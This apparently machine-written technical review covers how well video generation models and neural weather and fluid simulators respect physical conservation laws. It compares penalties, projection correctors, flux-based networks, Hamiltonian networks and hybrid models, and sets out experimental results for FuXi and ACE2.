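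Morpheus avoids this problem by checking both the equations of motion and the conserved quantities. The best model, a version of Wan 2.1, had a combined score of 0.66, but it also received the last frame of the real video. The best model that predicted the ending from several opening frames scored 0.59. Predicting the motion from a single frame was harder still. Morpheus gives zero to clips in which the object barely moves, since a motionless ball conserves energy perfectly. It also scores conserved quantities on the best quarter of each track, and using the whole track lowers the total scores by 0.05 to 0.10.

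The effect of model size is unclear. Thozhiyoor and colleagues argue that larger models do worse, and falling balls did accelerate less on average in the 14-billion-parameter Cosmos (1.51 m/s²) than in the 2-billion one (1.85 m/s²). But among the Wan models, they accelerated more in the larger one. In the crash tests, the larger Cosmos did much better than the smaller one, scoring 0.68 against 0.89 for momentum.

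Newer models have improved in some respects but not in others. Wan 2.2 sent the ball over two of six barriers that it should not have been able to clear, while the newer Wan 3.0 sent it over all four it faced. But balls in Wan 3.0 bounced fairly realistically off plates, while those in Wan 2.2 mostly slid along them. With three plates in a row, the three closed models, including Wan 3.0, got the order of the bounces right in 12 to 24 percent of clips, and the open models never did.

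Fine-tuning on suitable examples can help more than increasing model size. Thozhiyoor and colleagues fine-tuned a small Wan model on 100 clips of single falling balls, which raised the average acceleration of the balls in its videos from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The improvement carried over to two balls and to sliding blocks, which were not in the fine-tuning clips. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Cosmos model on crash videos, which improved its momentum score from 0.89 to 0.65 (lower is better), though part of that improvement may come from fewer videos missing the crash.

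### Realistic pictures and realistic motion

Visual quality is a poor guide to physical consistency. Of the five open models in the crash tests, Wan 2.2-5B kept the appearance and identity of the vehicles most stable but had the second-worst momentum score. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), which covers eight models and 40 tasks, also found a gap between videos' coherence over time and their performance on explicit physical tests.

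A vision-language model fine-tuned to assess physical plausibility did little better when Tragoudaras and colleagues tested it. It passed 24 percent of the real recordings and 14 percent of the generated ones, and it rejected every real video of a thrown object. Human judgments agreed better with the measurements. Across 42 videos, three people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the Morpheus scores.

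### What this means for robots and cars

None of these experiments trained or tested a robot or driving policy, so they don't measure how much the errors would change a policy's behaviour. For some tasks the effect could be large. A ball dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, but if it accelerates at only 1.8 m/s², it takes 1.05 seconds. A robot that had learned to catch from such videos would reach more than half a second too late.

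A simulator can still be useful for comparing policies if its errors affect all of them in the same way. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which carefully matched conventional simulations reliably predicted which robot policies would do better in reality.

Video models may be less reliable for this purpose because the prompt can change the outcome. Li and colleagues showed seven models a ball about to bounce off three plates toward a tray. When the prompt said the ball ends up in the tray, it landed there in at least 98 percent of usable clips from six of the models. For clips in which the ball had left its correct route, the researchers used a conventional simulator to continue the motion from the last correct bounce. In those six models, the ball reached the tray 14 to 76 percentage points more often in the videos than in the simulations. With a neutral prompt, the share of clips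 in which the ball reached the tray fell by 33 to 96 percentage points in all seven models, although many of those clips ended before the ball had settled.

A prompt that describes a robot's goal could similarly produce a video of success after a failed grasp. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies that found tests of robot policies in video models to be biased toward success. One of those studies links the bias to training data that contain mostly successes. Li and colleagues suggest that naming the goal in the prompt also contributes to the bias, and they recommend leaving it out.

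## How can conservation be enforced in a learned simulator?

A video model outputs only pixels, so its designers cannot directly reset the energy of a ball it shows. Models of weather, fluids and molecules output the physical quantities themselves, so their designers have more ways to enforce conservation. The weakest is a soft constraint, which penalises violations during training but does not rule them out. A hard constraint makes a chosen law hold exactly, up to rounding, either by correcting each prediction or by building the network so that it cannot break the law.

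### Penalties during training

A soft constraint adds a term to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × (violation)²

Training can encourage conservation by adding a penalty for violations to the loss, with a weight λ that sets how much the penalty counts. For water in the atmosphere, the violation might be the amount by which the predicted change differs from evaporation minus rainfall. The penalty is used only in training, so it doesn't slow the finished model.

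A penalty reduces a violation but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the lowest prediction error comes with a total that is wrong by b, and that moving the total away from that value raises the error by the square of the distance moved. Training then minimises

(x − b)² + λx²

where x is the violation that remains. The minimum is at x = b/(1 + λ), so a weight of 9 leaves a tenth of the violation, and no finite weight removes it all.

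The right weight is also hard to find. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators*, added penalties to a neural operator, a network that maps one whole field, such as the density of a gas, to a later one. In six of seven tests, the penalty cut the conservation error by only 11 to 27 percent. In the seventh, on a compressible gas, the error was too large for the paper's scale with or without the penalty. One test used a substance carried by a steady flow, for which the sum of the squared values should stay constant. Raising the weight λ from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased the prediction error in that test from 8.2 to 90 percent.

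Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with shallow-water simulations in *FluxNet*, where a penalty reduced the error in the total amount of water by a factor of 27 for one network and 5 for another.

If the designers know the equations, they can penalise violations at every point instead of in one total. For a law of the form ∂u/∂t + ∇·F = S, where F is the flow of u and S its sources, they compute the residual

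r = ∂u/∂t + ∇·F − S

from the network's output and add its square to the loss. Researchers call networks trained this way physics-informed neural networks. If r were zero everywhere, the law would hold both locally and globally. In practice a small residual remains, and the total changes by the sum of r over the whole domain without any physical cause. A residual of 0.01 mm of water a day is a three-hundredth of average rainfall. With the same sign everywhere, it would add 3.65 mm in a year, or 15 percent of the vapour in the atmosphere.

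This method slows training because the software must compute derivatives at every step. Six-hour time steps and 13 pressure levels are too coarse to compute these derivatives accurately for most weather equations. *A Structure-Preserving Graph Neural Solver for Parametric Hyperbolic Conservation Laws* (Jiang, Lv and Chen, 2026) also points out that a residual that was small in training can grow in long rollouts or unfamiliar conditions.

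### A loss in a compressed space

An ordinary loss scores each variable at each point separately, so it can't distinguish errors that are consistent with one another from errors that aren't. *Learning More Physically Realistic Dynamics in Machine-Learning Based Weather Forecasting* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a loss that can distinguish them without an explicit physical formula.

The idea comes from data assimilation, the method by which weather centres combine observations with a model. Suppose that errors in the wind and errors in the geostrophic wind, which follows from the pressure field, usually have a correlation of 0.9. If both winds are one unit too strong, they still match. If one is a unit too strong and the other a unit too weak, the balance is broken. The ordinary squared error is 2 in both cases. Weighting the errors by the inverse of their correlation matrix, whose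 eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, gives

matching errors: 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05

opposing errors: 2/0.1 = 20

so the loss now penalises the mismatch 19 times as heavily.

Each atmospheric state in the study contains 2.3 million numbers, so the full matrix would have about five trillion entries. Fan and colleagues avoided using this matrix with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed each state to about 70,000 numbers, called the latent representation. Good compression leaves little duplication among these numbers, so their errors are nearly uncorrelated, and a weighted sum of the squared errors approximates the full calculation. The loss therefore compares the compressed forecast with the compressed ERA5 state.

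The approximation assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs states accurately, that it behaves almost linearly near realistic states, and that the latent errors are nearly uncorrelated. Fan and colleagues checked the last two for their autoencoder but acknowledge that the assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly.

They trained a weather model similar to FengWu on a 1.4-degree grid, first on single six-hour steps with an ordinary loss. They then fine-tuned it on rollouts of up to 12 steps, using the latent loss for one version and the ordinary loss for another. In forecasts started on every day of 2020, the ordinary version lost 27 percent of its kinetic energy by day 10 and 41 percent by day 20. The latent version's kinetic energy loss averaged 3.6 percent over 30 days.

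To test the balance between wind and pressure, they divided the mismatch between the actual and geostrophic winds by the wind speed:

R = |v − v_g| / |v|

In the northern mid-latitudes, about halfway up the atmosphere, R stayed steady in the latent version for 30 days, averaging 1.7 percent below ERA5's value. In the ordinary version, R varied over time. After day 15, the geostrophic wind in nearly all the ordinary version's forecasts blew persistently from the east, whereas ERA5 has alternating easterly and westerly winds.

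Another experiment removed all but the largest patterns from the starting state. In ERA5, the smaller patterns make up about 0.21 percent of the variation in the height of the 500 hPa surface. The latent version regenerated nearly that much within two weeks, while the ordinary version stopped at about 0.05 percent.

But its forecasts were less accurate at long range. Over the first five days, the two versions' RMSEs were within 2 percent of each other for 48 of 69 variables. Later, the ordinary version was better on every variable, as usually happens when the other forecast keeps details that nobody can predict. In a test that reconstructed the atmosphere from simulated observations, the latent version did better on 66 of the 69 variables, with errors 2.7 percent smaller on average. With real observations, the difference was marginal.

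Fine-tuning with the latent loss takes about 1 + B/A times as much computation, where A and B are the numbers of parameters in the forecast model and the encoder. Forecasts take no longer, because the encoder is used only in training. But the loss contains no budget, so it doesn't guarantee that the model conserves air, water or energy.

### Projection onto a fixed total

A corrector guarantees a chosen total by adjusting the output after every step. Suppose a network predicts values p₁ to p_N for N cells of equal size, and the correct total is T. The smallest adjustment, measured by squared changes, minimises

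Σ (u_i − p_i)² subject to Σ u_i = T

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that every cell must change by the same amount, so

u_i = p_i + (T − Σp)/N

This correction is an orthogonal projection. The states with total T form a flat surface in the space of all states, and the correction moves the prediction to the nearest point on that surface.

If the true state also has total T, the projection can never raise the squared error. Let e_i be the error in each cell and ē the average error. The correction subtracts ē from every cell, and

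Σ e_i² = Σ (e_i − ē)² + Nē²

The first term on the right is the squared error after the correction. It is smaller than the original squared error by Nē², unless the total was already right. The table gives an example with four cells.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Prediction | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 0.60 |
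| After projection | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.24 |

The prediction is too high by 0.3 on average, so the projection subtracts 0.3 from each cell. But the third cell was already 0.1 too low, so its error grows to 0.4. The theorem applies only to the sum of the squared errors, not to the error in any single cell.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws*, prove the same result by splitting the field into waves. The average is the zero-frequency wave, and replacing it leaves the others unchanged. They added the correction to five networks on six equations. Conservation errors as large as 236 percent fell to at most about three parts in a million. Training took at most 2 percent longer, and prediction at most 8 percent longer.

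The theorem applies to a single prediction from a network that has finished training. In a rollout, the correction also changes the next input, and during training it changes what the network learns. When Dong and colleagues added the correction after training, the error fell in all 30 combinations of network and equation. When they trained with it in place, however, the error rose in four.

Liu and colleagues had a more serious failure when they trained a network with a projection. On an equation for materials that separate into two phases, its prediction error was nearly 100 percent, compared with 2 percent for the ordinary network, even though its total was exactly right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because training with the projection had produced a different network from the ordinary one.

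The theorem also requires the conservation law to be linear. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind speed, so the states with a given kinetic energy form a curved surface. In the earlier two-cell example, the wind is 20 m/s in one cell and zero in the other. The smoothed forecast of 10 m/s in both cells has half the correct energy of 200 joules. Changing it to the nearest forecast with the full energy, 14.1 m/s in both cells, raises the squared error from 200 to 234.

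### Correctors for air, water and energy

An atmospheric corrector has to handle several budgets, and its designers must choose which variable to adjust for each. The table compares the correctors that Sha and colleagues added to FuXi with those of the AI2 emulator, including the energy corrector that Clark, Arcomano and colleagues added in 2026.

| Budget | FuXi with correctors | AI2 emulator |
|---|---|---|
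| Dry air | Adjusts humidity below the 600 hPa level, using a ratio | Adds a constant to surface pressure |
| Global water | Multiplies rainfall by a ratio | Multiplies rainfall by a ratio |
| Water in each column | Not enforced | Sets the transport of water to whatever closes the budget |
| Energy | Adjusts temperature, using a ratio | Adds a constant to temperature (2026 version) |

ACE2's surface pressure correction is an orthogonal projection that takes account of the cells' different areas. It subtracts the average change in the pressure of dry air from every cell:

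p_s′ = p_s − ⟨change in dry-air pressure⟩

where the angle brackets denote a global average. The corrected average pressure can still be wrong if the predicted water vapour is wrong, because vapour contributes to the pressure too.

For rainfall P, both systems use

P′ = P × (⟨E⟩ − ⟨ΔW/Δt⟩) / ⟨P⟩

where E is evaporation and ΔW is the change in water vapour over the step. If evaporation is 3.0 mm a day and the vapour increases by 0.1, rainfall must average 2.9. A prediction of 3.2 therefore shrinks by about 9 percent everywhere.

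Multiplying the predicted rainfall by a ratio keeps dry places dry, whereas subtracting 0.3 mm everywhere would give them negative rainfall. But this scaling is not an orthogonal projection, so it can raise the squared error. If the true rainfall in two cells is 9 and 1 and the prediction is 9 and 2, scaling the prediction to the true total of 10 gives 8.18 and 1.82, and the squared error rises from 1 to 1.34.

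The dry-air corrector in FuXi unintentionally keeps the total water in the air constant. It multiplies the dry fraction of the air, 1 − q, by a ratio that restores the starting mass of dry air. Because Sha and colleagues compute this mass between fixed pressure levels, holding it constant also fixes the total water. Real water vapour varies with the seasons, though this matters little over ten days. In a climate simulation, the corrector would prevent the air from becoming moister as it warmed.

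For energy, Sha and colleagues add the net energy that entered during the step to the previous total. They divide the result by the predicted total to get a ratio γ and compute a new temperature at every point:

T′ = γT + (γ − 1)(L_v q + Φ_s + k)/c_p

where k is the kinetic energy per kilogram, and the other symbols are those of the energy formula given earlier. The equation multiplies the total energy at each point by γ and makes the whole change through temperature. They chose temperature because heat is by far the largest part of the total. Early in training, when predictions are poor, removing all the latent heat might not be enough to close the budget. The adjustment is usually small. Uncorrected FuXi's residual of about 20 watts per square metre amounts to about 0.04 degrees in each six-hour step.

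The humidity correction has to come before the energy correction, because changing the humidity also changes the latent heat and would upset the energy budget again. Both systems apply the corrections before computing the loss, so training adapts the network to them.

Large corrections can make early training unstable. Sha and colleagues suggest starting from a network partly trained without correctors. Clark and colleagues turned on the energy corrector only for the last phase of training, which used rollouts of several steps. By then the network could predict the terms of the budget well.

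In the single-step phase, the correctors lengthened each pass through FuXi's training data from 50 to 60 minutes. The network must also predict every flux in the budgets. In single precision, rounding limits how exactly the budgets close, and 5 to 20 percent of the dry-air residual remained. The energy residual fell from about 10¹⁶ to 10⁹ watts.

A corrector assumes that the predicted fluxes are right. If they supply 3 watts per square metre too much energy, the energy corrector warms the air by about 0.26 degrees in ten days, and the budget still closes. The water budget in each ACE2 column is exact for a similarly weak reason. The emulator predicts how much water the wind brings into a column, but the corrector replaces this prediction with

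transport = ΔW/Δt − (E − P′)

which absorbs any error in the other terms. Nothing requires this transport to match the predicted winds and humidity.

*ACE2* gives two reasons for leaving energy unconstrained. The energy budget is more complex than the others, and physics-based models such as SHiELD, which supplied some of the training data, have significant energy errors themselves.

### Learning where to correct

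Adding the same amount to every cell is the smallest correction, but it may not be the most likely one. If one cell's prediction is uncertain by 3 units and another's by 1, an excess in their total probably came mostly from the first. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the most likely correction takes 90 percent of the excess from the first cell, because its variance is nine times as large. Conventional fixers that correct mainly where gradients are steep are based on similar reasoning.

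Liu and colleagues let the network choose. Their corrector is

U′ = U + (T − ΣU)A

where U is the network's output and A is a learned list of positive fractions that add up to 1. The total is correct for any such list, and equal fractions give the orthogonal projection. In the four-cell example, the fractions 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0.2 would reduce the squared error from 0.60 to 0.014, far below the projection's 0.24. But if the corrector took the whole excess from the third cell, the error would rise to 2.28. The extra freedom comes without the projection theorem's guarantee.

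Liu and colleagues also developed a version for laws that fix a sum of squares, such as the total probability in quantum mechanics. If the sum should be c, the corrected output is

U′ = √(c/ΣU²) × [U − 2A(U·A)/(A·A)]

The square root gives the list of values the right length. The expression in brackets reflects the list in a plane that the network determines, and a reflection doesn't change length. Here, A can be any nonzero list.

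The corrector adds only a small network, but it can enforce only one law at a time, which must be linear or quadratic. More general laws usually require an iterative search for the nearest valid state at every step, which takes more computation and may not converge. In *Enforcing Conservation Laws in Neural Operators for Earth System Modeling*, White, Duruisseaux and colleagues (2025) report a correction layer for global constraints that increases running time only moderately. They prove that it can guarantee conservation if the starting state nearly satisfies the constraints.

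### Constraints on generative models

Diffusion models work in stages, so their designers must also decide when to apply a correction. Forcing every noisy stage to have the right total is a mistake, because it gives the network states unlike those it was trained on. In training, adding independent noise of size σ to each of N cells makes the total vary by about σ√N around the right value.

*Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) estimates the finished state, projects that estimate onto the constraint, and adds noise again before the next stage. The paper warns that repeated projection can pull samples toward the nearest valid states until the forecasts lose their variety.

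Correcting only the finished sample can also distort the ensemble by making its members differ too much from one another. In the earlier example of two cells with uncertainties of 3 and 1, knowing their total should reduce the first cell's uncertainty to 0.95. Drawing both values independently and splitting the correction equally leaves an uncertainty of 1.58, even though every ensemble member has the right total.

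Some methods work with models that are already trained. *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* (2025) imposes hard constraints on flow matching models, which transform noise into a sample along a learned path. The paper contrasts this with DiffusionPDE, which applies soft penalties to the equation's residual during sampling.

*Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) instead includes the projection in training, so the network learns to produce samples that need projection. For nonlinear laws, the projection takes up to three correction steps, each using exact derivatives of the constraint. For a larger problem, the method replaces these derivatives with a penalty that is less demanding to compute but does not guarantee that the law holds exactly.

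### Predicting the flows between cells

Correctors repair a total after the network has got it wrong. A network that predicts only how much moves from one cell to another can't get the total wrong in the first place. This is the principle behind conventional solvers that conserve mass, and Lan and colleagues built FluxNet on it. If F(i→j) is the amount that moves from cell i to cell j during a step, the new value in cell i is

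u_i(t+1) = u_i(t) − Σ_j F(i→j) + Σ_j F(j→i)

As in those solvers, what leaves one cell enters another, so even badly predicted flows leave the total unchanged. Each cell's budget also closes.

The same design can prevent negative values. FluxNet calculates the amount leaving cell i as

F(i→j) = u_i × α_i × π_ij

where α_i is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the shares π_ij add up to 1. A cell that holds 4 units and has an α of 0.3 sends out 1.2 units, divided among its neighbours. It can never send out more than it has. For an upper limit, such as the maximum density of cars on a road, the network instead predicts how much of a cell's remaining capacity its neighbours fill.

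Enforcing both limits together is harder. FluxNet makes one prediction of each kind and averages them, and it is penalized in training when the two disagree. The average conserves the total exactly but can fall slightly outside the limits. In a traffic simulation, 0.6 percent of the values were below the lower limit, by about 0.001 on average.

Lan and colleagues compared a penalty, a corrector and FluxNet on shallow water, using the same type of network in each. The table shows the largest errors in the totals, in the paper's units.

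| Method | Error in total water | Error in total eastward momentum | Points with negative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.051 | 15 | 3.15% |
| Penalty | 0.0019 | 2.3 | 1.24% |
| Projection | 0.0000003 | 13 | 0 |
| FluxNet | 0.00000003 | 0.000006 | 0 |

The projection restored the water but hardly changed the momentum error. Lan and colleagues attribute this error to how the correction interacts with the coupled fields, but the network without constraints had about the same error, so a simpler explanation is that the projection left momentum uncorrected. FluxNet conserves momentum by treating it as another quantity that moves between cells. Part of the momentum travels with the water, and the network predicts a separate flow for the effect of pressure.

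Earlier networks of this kind predict a rate of flow between neighbouring cells and multiply it by the time step. The step must then be short enough that nothing crosses more than about one cell, a limit called the CFL condition. FluxNet instead predicts the total amount moved during the step and can send it to more distant cells. In the traffic simulation, when steps were ten times as long as the reference solver's, FluxGNN, which predicts rates, was more accurate than FluxNet. When steps were 50 times as long, FluxGNN's errors grew out of control, while FluxNet remained stable.

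Longer steps require more outputs, because the network must predict a flow to every cell within reach. A wind of 50 m/s travels 1,080 km in six hours, which is about 39 cells on a quarter-degree grid. A square neighbourhood with that radius contains 6,240 other cells, compared with about 440 on a one-degree grid. A global weather model with six-hour steps would therefore need a much larger neighbourhood than Lan and colleagues tested. Their largest radius was four cells, in simulations of an alloy separating into two phases.

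In the alloy simulations, FluxNet also needed long time steps to run faster than a conventional solver on the same graphics chip. With steps 10 times as long as the solver's, its running time was almost double. It was 3.8 times faster than the solver with steps 100 times as long and 17 times faster with steps 1,000 times as long, but its error was largest with the longest steps.

Using FluxNet requires knowing that a quantity is conserved, but not the equations of motion. Lan and colleagues tested it only on quantities without sources. Rain and evaporation would need a separate step that accounts for the water added and removed.

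Jiang and colleagues use more of the known physics in a solver for supersonic flow. Their network predicts the state of the gas on each side of a boundary between cells. A conventional formula called a Riemann solver then calculates how much mass, momentum and energy cross the boundary. All three quantities are conserved, and their flows are consistent with one another because they are calculated from the same predicted states. The method requires known flow equations, but it ran more than 100 times faster than detailed reference simulations.

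### Networks with a built-in law

A Hamiltonian network predicts a single energy function H and derives the motion from it. For a position q and a momentum p, the equations are

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

These equations have the skew-symmetric form that some conventional solvers use, so H stays constant whatever function the network learns. Molecular models that compute forces as energy gradients rely on the same principle.

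The network conserves the energy function it has learned, which may not be the true one. Suppose an oscillator's true energy is (p² + q²)/2, but the network has learned (p² + 1.1q²)/2. If the simulated oscillator starts at rest at q = 1, its true energy starts at 0.5, rises to 0.55 each time it passes through q = 0, and then returns to 0.5. This error stays bounded, but a poor time-stepping method can still make the energy drift, as in a conventional solver. Without extra terms, the basic design also can't represent friction or a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, such as the atmosphere.

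Momentum can be conserved in the same way. Total momentum is constant if moving the whole system sideways doesn't change its energy function, and angular momentum is constant if rotating the system doesn't change it. Both follow from Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws. Liu and colleagues cite a network by Müller that uses the theorem, but the method works only for systems whose motion follows from a Lagrangian, a function closely related to the energy.

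For an incompressible fluid, the law to enforce is that the same amount flows into every small region as flows out. In two dimensions, a network can predict a stream function ψ and compute the velocities from it:

u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x

The rate at which the flow spreads apart is ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y. Substituting the formulas gives ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x, which is always zero. In more dimensions, the network predicts a skew-symmetric matrix of functions instead of ψ, and their second derivatives cancel in pairs. If time is one of the dimensions, the same method can conserve the mass of a fluid whose density changes.

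The guarantee is local and needs no correction, but it covers only linear laws and requires computing extra derivatives. On a grid, the cancellation is exact only if the model and the test approximate derivatives in compatible ways.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps a conventional solver for the large-scale flow and uses neural networks for processes too small for its grid, such as the formation of clouds. Each step adds two changes:

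new state = old state + change from the solver + change from the network

NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver with a neural network. The solver enforces the constraints built into its equations and numerical method, including hydrostatic balance, but these don't constrain the network's part. If the solver conserves water exactly and the network then removes 2 mm of vapour from a column, the total is wrong unless the model also produces 2 mm of rain or cloud. Designers can prevent this error by computing one of the network's outputs from the others so that the column's water budget balances. Sha and colleagues cite hybrid models whose learned components conserve mass and energy.

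Hybrid models need known equations, and their solver's stability limits how long each time step can be. Purely learned emulators such as ACE2 get much of their speed from not having this limit. Using a solver also doesn't guarantee a stable simulation. *ACE2* reports that about a third of NeuralGCM's simulations became unstable before reaching 30 years.

### The methods compared

Of these methods, only a corrector or constrained sampling can be added to a trained model without retraining it. The others must be part of training, either from the start or in a later phase.

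| Method | What it enforces | Global or local | Exact? | Main cost | Needs known equations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a total | Any total computed from the output | Usually global | No | Finding the right weight | Only the formula for the total |
| Equation residual | The equations in the loss | Local | No | Derivatives during training | Yes |
| Latent-space loss | Learned relations between variables, but no conservation law | Both | No | An autoencoder and slower fine-tuning | No |
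| Projection or ratio | Chosen totals, such as air, water or energy | Global | Yes, up to rounding | Usually small; about 20% longer single-step training for FuXi | Only the budgets |
| Learnable corrector | One total or sum of squares | Global | Yes, up to rounding | A small extra network | Only the law |
| Constrained sampling | Chosen constraints on generated states | Either | If the projection is exact | Extra calculations while sampling | Only the constraints |
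| FluxNet | Quantities that move between cells | Both | Yes, up to rounding | More outputs for longer steps | No |
| Learned states with a Riemann solver | Mass, momentum and energy of a gas | Both | Yes, up to rounding | A flow calculation at every boundary | Yes |
| Hamiltonian network | A learned energy function | Whole system | Yes, apart from time-step errors | Derivatives at every step | Only their general form |
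| Divergence-free output | A linear law, such as conservation of mass | Both | Yes, with compatible derivatives | Derivatives of the output | Only the law |
| Hybrid model | What the solver conserves, if the learned part does too | Depends on the solver | Depends on both parts | Shorter time steps | Yes |

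## Does enforcing conservation make the predictions right?

Enforcing a conservation law often makes predictions slightly more accurate, but it sometimes makes them worse. It helps most when a network has little data to learn from, but it can't correct a network that has learned the wrong causes. In the most thorough experiment so far, an energy constraint slowed an emulator's false warming, but only better training data stopped it.

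### FuXi with and without correctors

Sha and colleagues trained two versions of FuXi on a one-degree grid, one with their correctors for dry air, water and energy and one without, and compared the forecasts for 2020 and 2021. The rate at which the air gained or lost energy ranged from about −10 to +20 watts per square metre without the correctors and from −10 to +10 with them.

From about day four, the corrected version also had a lower RMSE for pressure, temperature and wind, and its advantage grew with lead time. The paper's conclusion attributes gains of typically 5 percent, and up to 10 percent for humidity, to the correctors. But the results section gives similar figures for the advantage of both versions over ECMWF's IFS, so the gain from the correctors alone must be smaller. For the heat and radiation flows examined in the paper, the correctors' gain was only 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

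Rainfall forecasts improved more. The uncorrected version forecast drizzle in places that should have been dry, such as the Sahara and the South Pole, and its global rainfall was about 0.08 mm a day higher than the corrected version's. On a score that sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy, the uncorrected version was about 20 percent worse than the IFS for the first two days. The corrected version was slightly worse than the IFS for three days and 5 to 7 percent better at longer lead times.

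The corrector fixes only the global total, but Sha and colleagues explain that it also removes drizzle from deserts by changing what the network learns. Suppose that 6 mm of rain falls on half the world and none on the other half, and the network predicts 6 mm and 0.2 mm. The mean squared error is 0.02. The corrector multiplies all the rain by 3/3.1 to restore the correct average of 3 mm. The wet half now gets 5.81 mm and the dry half 0.19 mm, which raises the error to 0.037. False drizzle therefore adds nearly twice as much to the loss, so training removes more of it.

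The correctors made no difference to blurring, and both versions lost the same amount of small-scale energy.

The reason the other variables improved is less clear. Sha and colleagues suggest that the correctors stop small losses of moisture and heat from accumulating, and that more accurate temperatures and humidities then improve related variables. But they trained only one network of each kind, so chance differences in training could explain part of the gain. They also turned on all the correctors together, so their results don't separate the effect of each one.

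In a second study, *Investigating the contribution of terrain-following coordinates and conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) also changed the vertical coordinate. Pressure levels cut through mountains, so some of their values are for points below the ground. Terrain-following levels run parallel to the ground near the surface. The researchers compared rainfall predictions from three versions of FuXi with satellite measurements.

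| Version | Forecasts of drizzle (0.1 mm a day) | Forecasts of heavy rain (25 mm a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure levels, with correctors | Good | Worst of the three |
| Terrain-following levels, no correctors | Worst of the three | Good |
| Terrain-following levels, with correctors | Good | Good |

The correctors reduced drizzle but didn't affect forecasts of heavy rain, which improved because of the new terrain-following levels. When a band of moist air reached the Pacific Northwest in February 2020, the pressure-level version forecast about 15 mm too little rain on the windward side of the coastal mountains, even though it had the correctors. Both terrain-following versions came close to the measured amounts. Someone who compared only the third version with the original FuXi could wrongly credit conservation with the better forecasts of heavy rain.

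The satellite comparison also strengthens the evidence on drizzle. ERA5 itself has too much drizzle, so the correctors moved the forecasts away from an error in their training data.

### Equal conservation, unequal accuracy

Simulations of simple equations allow a cleaner comparison, because the correct answer is known and the conservation law holds exactly. Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary neural operator with two versions that conserve a chosen total exactly. One uses a projection, and the other uses their learned corrector, which determines how to distribute the adjustment. To check whether the extra parameters alone would help, they also added the corrector's network to the ordinary model without enforcing any law. The table shows prediction errors for three of their seven tests.

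| Test | No constraint | Projection | Learned corrector | Extra network only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material separating into two phases | 2.01% | 99.7% | 1.65% | 2.23% |
| Shallow water | 0.26% | 0.30% | 0.23% | 0.28% |
| Quantum particle (linear Schrödinger equation) | 0.38% | 0.39% | 0.32% | 1.61% |

The projection and the learned corrector both had a conservation error of zero, but the projection was 60 times less accurate than the corrector in the first test. In the quantum test, the projection's disadvantage was smaller than the variation between training runs. For reference, a forecast of zero everywhere would have a prediction error of 100 percent.

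The learned corrector reduced the average error by 3 to 52 percent in all 21 combinations of three networks and seven tests. The extra network alone generally didn't help, so the improvement came from how the corrector enforced the law. The corrector's advantage can also grow over a rollout. On a nonlinear version of the quantum equation, predictions with and without the corrector were both accurate after one step, but after ten steps the uncorrected error had grown much larger.

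### An energy constraint compared with better data

ACE2-SOM, the emulator that warmed its atmosphere too fast when carbon dioxide quadrupled, might be fixed by enforcing energy conservation or by training it on data that separates the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies, separately and together, in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2 in global machine learned weather-climate emulators*.

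For the new data, they ran nine five-year simulations with SHiELD, the physics-based model that the emulator imitates. The ocean warmed steadily by one degree a year, while the carbon dioxide level X changed every 30 days according to

X = 2ⁿX₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level. Carbon dioxide therefore ranged from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times that level, whatever the temperature of the ocean. A network that used carbon dioxide to infer the warmth of the ocean would make large errors on these data, so training discourages the shortcut.

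The researchers trained emulators with and without the new data and with and without the energy constraint. They trained each of the four combinations twice, from different random starting weights, which made eight emulators. Every emulator learned from 90 years of simulated weather, so those with the new data had no more data in total than the others. All eight conserved dry air and water.

They then quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, starting from 36 different months, and followed each simulation for 90 days. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warmed gradually, while the stratosphere cooled from about 222.5 to 215 K in two months. ACE2-SOM completed the stratospheric cooling in less than 15 days. The table shows how the new emulators responded.

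| | Without the new data | With the new data |
|---|---|---|
| No energy constraint | Temperatures changed too fast, but more slowly than in ACE2-SOM | Matched SHiELD and nearly conserved energy |
| Energy constraint | Changes slowed further, but were still too fast | Matched SHiELD |

Even the emulators with neither remedy did better than ACE2-SOM. They had a newer probabilistic design and were trained on a wider range of ocean temperatures. The energy constraint helped further, but only training on the new data produced the right pace of change. The emulator trained on those data approximately conserved energy even without the constraint, because it had learned how the atmosphere responds.

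In a ten-year simulation, the emulator with the energy constraint but without the new data didn't reach the correct climate. ACE2-SOM had reached it, though much too soon and by violating energy conservation. A simulator can therefore conserve energy better and still end up further from the correct climate.

Clark and colleagues call the constraint too crude to fix the response, for two reasons. It makes the air's energy match the predicted energy flows, which can be wrong. It also changes the temperature by the same amount everywhere. After carbon dioxide quadruples, the lower atmosphere should warm and the stratosphere should cool, and a uniform adjustment can't produce both.

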